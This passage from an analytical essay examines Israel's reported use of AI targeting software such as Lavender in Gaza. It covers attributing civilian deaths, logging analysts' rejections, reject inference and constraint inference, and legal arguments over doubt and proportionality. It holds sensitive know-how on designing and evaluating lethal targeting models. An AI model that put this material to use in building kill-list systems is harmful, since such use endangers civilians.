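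Even with perfect records, investigators couldn't assign each death to just one of these causes. Suppose a man wrongly marked as a target lives in a small apartment block with 20 other people, four of them on his floor, and an unguided bomb kills all 21. Correct identification would have saved everyone, as would a limit of five civilian deaths per strike. Attacking him in the street would have saved 20 people, and a bomb that destroyed only his floor would have saved 16. Investigators can ask how many people would have lived if one decision had been different, but they can't add up the answers, which here would total 78 lives saved in a strike that killed 21.

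The software could also raise the toll without making any mistakes, by increasing the number of strikes. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, because even an accurate system makes far more attacks possible. But in his account of the cabinet exchange, Netanyahu reportedly told Halevi, "I don't care about targets", and ordered him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily even without a list of targets.

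Blaise Misztal argues the opposite in JINSA's *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says*. He says a 2021 strike on a tunnel brought down the residential building above it, and that the Gospel and mapping drones have probably helped the military avoid repeating that. This is plausible for tunnels, but it doesn't address a policy of bombing junior militants at home. Both men are comparing the war with a hypothetical one fought without the software, and casualty counts can't show how many people would have died in the hypothetical war.

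### What a strike file would need

To attribute deaths to a system's proposals, investigators would need files on individual strikes. At a minimum, those files would have to show whether software or a person first proposed the target.

| Possible cause | What the file would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Wrong person | The man's score, the threshold that day, who died, and later evidence on whether he was a militant |
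| Strike on a home | The time of the last confirmed sighting, the time of the strike, and any chance to attack him elsewhere |
| Permissive limit | The expected civilian deaths, the limit in force, and the actual deaths |
| Weapon | The bomb used, the alternatives available, and how much of the building it destroyed |

Investigators would also need comparable strikes that analysts had proposed without the software. If, for example, 12% of 500 software-proposed strikes killed the wrong man, compared with 5% of 500 analyst-proposed strikes, the difference would be 35 strikes. But if officers used the software for junior men and their own research for commanders, as Abraham's sources say, the comparison would partly measure how hard each group was to identify. Investigators would have to compare strikes on men of similar rank, in the same weeks and under the same limits.

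The military could test Lavender more simply, without strike files, by counting how many of the people it marked appear among the 47,653 names in the intelligence database. If 30,000 of 37,000 did, at least 81% would be militants by the directorate's own standard. Only names from documents that soldiers captured after Lavender scored people would provide an independent check, because appearing in Hamas files could itself raise a score. A missing name wouldn't prove that a man was a civilian. No source reports that anyone has made this comparison.

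Whether software or a person first proposed each target may be the hardest fact to recover. A former senior official told the *Washington Post* that daily intelligence reports didn't separate algorithms' findings from people's. If target files didn't either, even the military's own investigators could not now work out which strikes began with the software.

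## Whether recorded rejections would teach restraint

A target file that recorded who or what had proposed each target could also record why an analyst rejected one. Keeping the rejections and their reasons would take little effort, and it would have let engineers distinguish pattern A from pattern B in the earlier example.

The argument for better records is therefore strong when the aim is to recognise militants. But restraint also includes sparing a man who is certainly a militant, because of the people around him or because his death would achieve little. That kind of restraint is much harder to learn from past decisions.

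### What a useful log would contain

The simplest remedy is to log every candidate an analyst examines, with the decision, the reason and how the candidate came up. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, correct for biased labels by accounting for how the labels arose when they train the model. An entry such as "opened because an informant named him" would give engineers information for this correction that they otherwise have to guess.

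The reason is needed because a refusal can reflect several different judgements:

| Reason for the refusal | How to label the man | What else engineers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper now has the militant's old phone | The shopkeeper is a civilian | Which phone records mislead the model |
| The evidence is too thin | Leave him unlabelled | Where analysts lack information |
| Eleven relatives are in the house | Militant, if analysts confirmed it | What civilian cost the commander refused |
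| Nobody has seen him for seven hours | Militant, if analysts confirmed it | How quickly a location goes out of date |
| No aircraft is free | Militant, if analysts confirmed it | Nothing about restraint |

In a log of only "yes" and "no", all five cases would look the same.

A commander who refuses to strike a house because of the risk to civilians is ruling out only that house at that hour. He may spare a squad leader at 2 a.m. because the man's relatives are asleep around him, then approve an attack the next morning when the man is alone on a road. The squad leader's calls and contacts, which the model uses to score him, are the same in both cases. To learn from the two decisions, engineers would need a separate model whose inputs included the house, the time and the weapon.

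The Israeli military already sees combat as a source of data. In February 2024, Brigadier General Yael Grossman, who commanded its Lotem technology unit, told a conference that "friction creates data" and that this helped the army develop its systems faster, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. She did not mention refusals, but an army that already collects combat data could record those too.

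### Checking a random sample in depth

A log records hasty judgements along with careful ones. To find out which were right, the military could draw 100 flagged candidates at random each week and have two analysts review each one without seeing the score or the original decision. At five hours per review, the longest time the *Washington Post*'s sources mentioned, this would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. Those sources described an operation of about 300 soldiers, so the check would occupy about one in twelve.

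With a sample of that size, the military could estimate a precision near 90% to within about six percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall to 76%, as in the earlier example of a lowered threshold. Smaller samples of people whom officers had rejected or the program had never flagged would show which militants the system was missing.

### Reject inference

Banks have a similar problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay a loan only if they grant it. The credit industry uses the term "reject inference" for methods that estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. In a simple version, a bank trains a model on the borrowers it accepted, predicts outcomes for the people it rejected, adds those predictions to the data and retrains the model.

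Suppose a bank rejects 200 applicants whose recorded details match those of borrowers who default 20% of the time. The bank adds them to its training data as 160 people who repay and 40 who default. But its loan officers may have rejected them for reasons not recorded on the form, and 100 of them might actually have defaulted. Retraining can't expose this error, because the added outcomes are the model's own predictions.

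Even this imperfect method requires the rejected application forms. If the 2021 account is right, the Israeli military had not kept the equivalent. A bank can do better by lending to a few applicants it would normally reject and seeing who repays, at the risk of losing some money. An army can't test its rejections by attacking people it has cleared, so it would have to investigate a random sample of those people instead.

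### Inferring limits from options not taken

Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed a more ambitious method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the aims that would explain a person's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry assume that engineers already know the person's aim and the available options, and look for prohibitions that would explain why the person avoided some of those options. For example, if people crossing a room to a door always walk around the same patch of floor, something is probably in the way. The researchers tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

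The method gives each possible course of action a probability, which is higher the better it serves the aim. Forbidding some actions shifts their probability to the ones that remain. The algorithm looks for the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out anything people actually did, then repeats the search. In a simple case where people face the same choice *n* times, and a prohibition removes a share *p* of the probability each time, it makes the observed behaviour more likely by a factor of:

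(1 ÷ (1 − *p*))ⁿ

Suppose a commander who cared only about destroying rocket launchers would strike one beside an occupied school 70% of the time and wait 30% of the time. If commanders waited on all 20 occasions when they could have struck, that record is about 29 billion times more likely under a ban on such strikes than if they cared only about destroying launchers. With only two occasions, it would be about 11 times more likely, which is much weaker evidence of a ban.

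Engineers can make this inference only if they have a record of the 20 occasions. A database of strikes alone would contain no attacks on launchers beside a school, but that would also be true if no launcher had ever stood there. For each occasion, the engineers would need to know what the commander could have done, whether he had an aircraft available and what he knew about the school.

The method also infers the limits that commanders followed, which may not be the right ones. Applied to strikes from October 2023, when officers could accept up to 20 expected civilian deaths, it would probably find a limit of about 20. If engineers then built that number into the software, a limit set by a wartime order could stay in use after the war.

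### Restraint that leaves no file

All these methods require someone to have made a record. If an analyst notices a man's daily calls to a squad leader, recognises him as the barber and never opens a file, there is no recorded rejection to learn from. A strike can also lapse without anyone deciding to cancel it, for example when a pilot waits for children to leave a courtyard until he runs low on fuel, and the target is gone before another aircraft arrives. Engineers could find some lapsed strikes by comparing approvals with attacks, but they wouldn't learn from this why the strikes never happened.

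In earlier wars, according to officers Abraham interviewed, the military reserved strikes on homes for senior commanders. This was the most important restraint, but it may have left almost no recorded rejections, because analysts had little reason to open files on foot soldiers. Even a perfect log would have contained few of these men, so a model couldn't have learned the restraint from its rejections. Even if it had, the orders issued after 7 October would have overridden that restraint.

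Recorded rejections also don't correct wrong approvals. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a report from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises an argument from Ben Daniel's essay in +972. According to the report, when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the military recorded that person as a "terrorist", which made it impossible to check for errors. The report also says that by August 2026 the military had examined only about 150 cases, compared with tens of thousands of attacks.

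TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, and the claim about "everyone" is probably too broad, since the military's intelligence database distinguished certain from probable deaths. But if some units kept records this way, a shopkeeper killed by mistake would remain in the file as a correct target. Training on that file would push a model to distinguish him from other shopkeepers whom analysts had rightly cleared, and any difference it learned would be meaningless.

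### In doubt, a civilian

Two rules in the laws of war bear on these decisions. One, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cites in its criticism of Lavender, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. The other is proportionality, which This is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War* describes as avoiding civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Both rules appear in a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined that treaty, but it accepts proportionality as binding customary law.

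The rule on doubt doesn't specify a percentage. Suppose engineers have correctly calculated that a mechanic and a student each have a 90% chance of being a militant. Analysts have already listened to the mechanic's calls, traced the owner of his phone and consulted an informant, but some uncertainty remains. The student's 90% comes entirely from the model, and an hour's work would show whether his phone used to belong to someone else.

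Commanders must also do what is feasible to verify a target, so they would break the law if they bombed the student without that hour's work, whether or not it would be legal to bomb the mechanic. A score can't reflect this difference because it doesn't show what analysts could still find out.

Engineers could try to build the presumption of civilian status into a model by treating every doubtful case as a negative example. This would lower the scores of similar people and probably spare some of them. But the presumption is a rule about how to treat a man, and applying it does not establish that he is a civilian. The scores would no longer measure how likely people were to be militants, so analysts would have a worse guide to which files needed checking. It would be better to keep the scores as estimates of that likelihood and write the presumption into the rules for approving a strike.

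Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of systems such as Lavender into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines the duty to verify at these stages. Recorded rejections would help most with classification, when analysts judge whether a particular man is a fighter. They can't settle which kinds of people the military may lawfully attack, because analysts apply the definition their superiors give them. They also don't show whether the man is in the targeted house. Human Rights Watch considers phone locations estimated from cell towers unlikely to be accurate, so the military could bomb the wrong building even after classifying the man correctly.

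### Weighing lives against military advantage

Proportionality is even harder to express as a score because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Planners can estimate the number of deaths, but the advantage depends on what the target would otherwise do. Killing a foot soldier asleep at home usually gains very little, while killing the same man as he loads a rocket aimed at a town may save lives within minutes.

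*Bericht* (2026), a report by the German data protection association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, summarises a talk Rehak gave on Lavender in May 2026. According to the report, the system stores acceptable numbers of civilian deaths, and the lower a person's score, the fewer deaths it allows. The officers Abraham interviewed tied the limit to rank and did not describe a link to the score. If Rehak is right, the system uses the military's certainty about a man as a measure of how much the military would gain by killing him. A foot soldier whose name appears on a captured payroll might score 99, while a probable brigade commander scores 70.

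Rehak also points out that because the limit for junior targets was lower, strikes on them should have required more precision than the cheap bombs the military used could offer. He infers that cost and availability mattered more than protecting civilians, which fits the officers' explanation.

A model could still help with proportionality in a limited way. Engineers could train it on thousands of recorded decisions, including each target's rank, the expected deaths and the commander's choice, to predict what commanders would normally approve. It could then warn an officer who was about to approve a very unusual strike. But if earlier commanders regularly accepted 15 civilian deaths to kill a foot soldier, the model would give no warning about the next such strike.

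In *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (University of Amsterdam, 2026), Woodcock explains that terms such as "feasible precautions" and "excessive" harm leave commanders considerable discretion. They have to judge what is reasonable, and the meaning of "reasonable" develops through practice. She argues that AI can shape this discretion. For instance, if every unit reviews names in 20 seconds, an officer who insists on an hour may start to seem obstructive, and commanders may expect fewer precautions even though the law hasn't changed.

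### Woodcock and Rehak's case against Lavender

Woodcock and Rehak set out their full legal argument in *Automating civilian harm*, a paper for a computing conference in June 2026. In *Automatisierte Todeslisten*, the German version of their interview about the paper, they say the reported use of Lavender systematically violated international law. Woodcock argues that 20-second reviews clearly failed the duty to check whether a target was lawful. Rehak adds that when the day's targets ran out and aircraft were still available, the military lowered the threshold until it had enough new targets. He thinks this shows there was never a material basis for attacking the people on the list.

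The argument about review is convincing for any unit that worked this way, though the evidence shows that others took much longer. The argument about the threshold depends on what happened to people above it. If officers attacked them after a token check, who counted as a militant depended partly on how many aircraft were available, which is incompatible with the rule on doubt. But if an analyst properly investigated each name, lowering the threshold only gave him more files to read, and lowering it when he had time to read them would be lawful. The military says Lavender worked in this second way. B.'s account supports Rehak, but B. is the only officer who has described the lower threshold.

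Rehak also makes a weaker claim, that the statistical approach permits no serious distinction between civilians and lawful targets. His reason is that nobody knows exactly how the military calculates the score or sets the threshold. But a secret formula can still be accurate, and secrecy only prevents outsiders from checking it. A stronger argument would be that analysts select whom to examine, which can make a model trained on their approvals rank people wrongly.

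Woodcock also cites the arms company Elbit Systems, which reported 850,000 targets detected in real time between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 1,040 a day. She takes the figures to suggest that the military had targeted half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. This doesn't follow, because a real-time detection system might count the same vehicle every time it moved, and her estimate of 1,000 potential targets a day covers Lebanon as well as Gaza. Elbit's figure also isn't comparable with the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked.

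Rehak goes further in the abstract of another talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), where he says the "actual goal" of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The reported bombing of families at home shows that officers accepted such harm on a large scale. To show that harm was the goal, he would also need evidence of what the people who ordered and configured the systems intended. He is more persuasive in his May talk, where he argues that debates about whether machines or humans decide distract from the responsibility of politicians, military leaders and the companies involved.

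### When each strike looks lawful

Woodcock and Rehak mainly object to how the military identified and approved targets. In his November 2026 essay, Ben Daniel makes an argument that would apply even if the military had identified everyone correctly. He says Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and AI gave them the means. The software supplied thousands of targets that officers could approve one at a time, which made the bombing as a whole look like a series of legally defensible decisions.

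He also argues that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". Suppose a better system halves the civilian deaths per strike from ten to five but allows 4,000 strikes instead of 1,000. Total civilian deaths would double from 10,000 to 20,000. Ben Daniel says this has happened before, with more unintended people dying as Israeli bombs became more accurate. The wars also differed in length and purpose, so the correlation doesn't prove that accuracy was the cause, but his reasoning is sound. If the expected civilian deaths from a strike limit how often commanders attack, reducing them may lead to more attacks.

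If a model learned from rejections to leave out civilians such as barbers, its target lists would contain fewer mistakes, and lawyers could approve them more easily. A government determined to bomb heavily might then kill more people overall, even if it targeted fewer men by mistake. This possibility is a serious objection to relying on better records.

Ben Daniel is right that proportionality applies to one attack at a time. International law also has rules about patterns of killing, including the law on genocide. He calls this war a genocide, which Israel rejects. But a lawyer reviewing a single file can't judge a whole campaign. Someone would have to keep a running total of expected and actual civilian deaths and have the authority to stop the bombing when it rose too high. The military briefly limited the number of civilians it could endanger to 500 a day, which shows that a cumulative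 rule is practical but can be extremely permissive.

### Was software or policy decisive?

Several critics of the war think the debate gives software too much importance. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the technology was problematic but that the military's use of it came down to "human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant said that AI gave militaries a rationale for being more violent and careless. Reboot's *Ghost in a rhetorical machine* argues that talk of an "AI-enabled" genocide is a dangerous distraction because the term "AI" hides what people intend.

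In the same +972 article, two legal scholars emphasised the software more. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg was struck by how much autonomy and reliability the army had attributed to it. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said relying too heavily on these systems made the devastation appear rational. This is close to Merchant's point. If officers find it easier to approve a strike because a machine has suggested it, the software affects their behaviour even though they remain responsible.

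Ben Daniel attributes more to the software than Campbell or Merchant does. Whether he is right depends partly on what the army would have done without it about the shortage of approved targets that Halevi described to Netanyahu. If the army would have refused to bomb without approved targets, the software removed an obstacle by producing them quickly. The software mattered less if the army would have dropped the requirement under pressure. The shortage ended within weeks, so the army never had to choose.

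The evidence suggests that policy was the main reason so many civilians could die in each strike, because the higher limit came before the general approval of Lavender's lists. The software is more likely to have influenced the number of strikes, since it supplied junior targets faster than analysts could. Ben Daniel and the critics who emphasise policy may therefore both be right, because the total killed depended on both the number of strikes and the deaths in each.

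The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* makes a broader version of the argument about policy, that restraint comes from political systems and not from precision. It says autocracies have used precise weapons against civilian life in Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and Syria, while open media and public opinion protect civilians in democracies. Gaza is a difficult case for this theory because Israel has competitive elections and journalists who published much of the testimony against its army. However, the people being bombed could not vote in those elections.

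### The argument for the tools

Defenders of the software argue that it helps people make lawful decisions. An analyst who can search all the relevant intelligence at once may discover that a suspected command post has become a shelter. According to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by NZ Herald, the military's technology also predicts how many civilians an attack might affect, which helps Israel comply with international law. Commanders must take every feasible precaution, so an army with software that could detect a family in a house might even have a legal duty to use it.

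*Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts part of this argument. It calls the claim that such tools could reduce civilian harm reasonable on the surface, if engineers design them well and militaries use them lawfully. But it says reports from Gaza have proved that assumption false and reveal a broader failure to follow the laws of war. On this view, a good legal review of the software before the war would not have been enough, because the military could still have used it unlawfully.

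*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) contrasts the military's statement that analysts verify each target against international law with reports that operators could leave the decision to the system, which limits the chance to challenge a target. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argues that the case for AI targeting also shifted in Gaza, from accuracy to faster destruction. She cites the military spokesman Daniel Hagari, who said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". He was speaking about the bombing in general, so his remark doesn't prove what every targeting unit was trying to do, but it makes it harder to defend the software as part of a campaign that put precision first.

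### Disagreements of fact and of principle

Many of these disputes would narrow if the military released its records of review times, refusals and commanders' decisions. Woodcock, Rehak and the military could then check their claims against the same evidence.

If the files showed that analysts had spent an hour on every name, that 98% of the men were militants, and that commanders had considered each strike separately, Woodcock's objection to the brief reviews would fail. The military would also have good evidence that its software had supported human judgement. But Ben Daniel's central objection would remain, because 5,000 such strikes, each killing one junior militant and five civilians, would still have killed 25,000 civilians.

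A defender could reply that commanders had judged each of those strikes proportionate, and that Hamas had endangered the civilians by operating among them. Ben Daniel could answer that no sound judgement would accept the deaths of five civilians to kill a foot soldier at home, especially thousands of times. Even complete records of past strikes couldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is over whether the strikes were justified rather than what happened.
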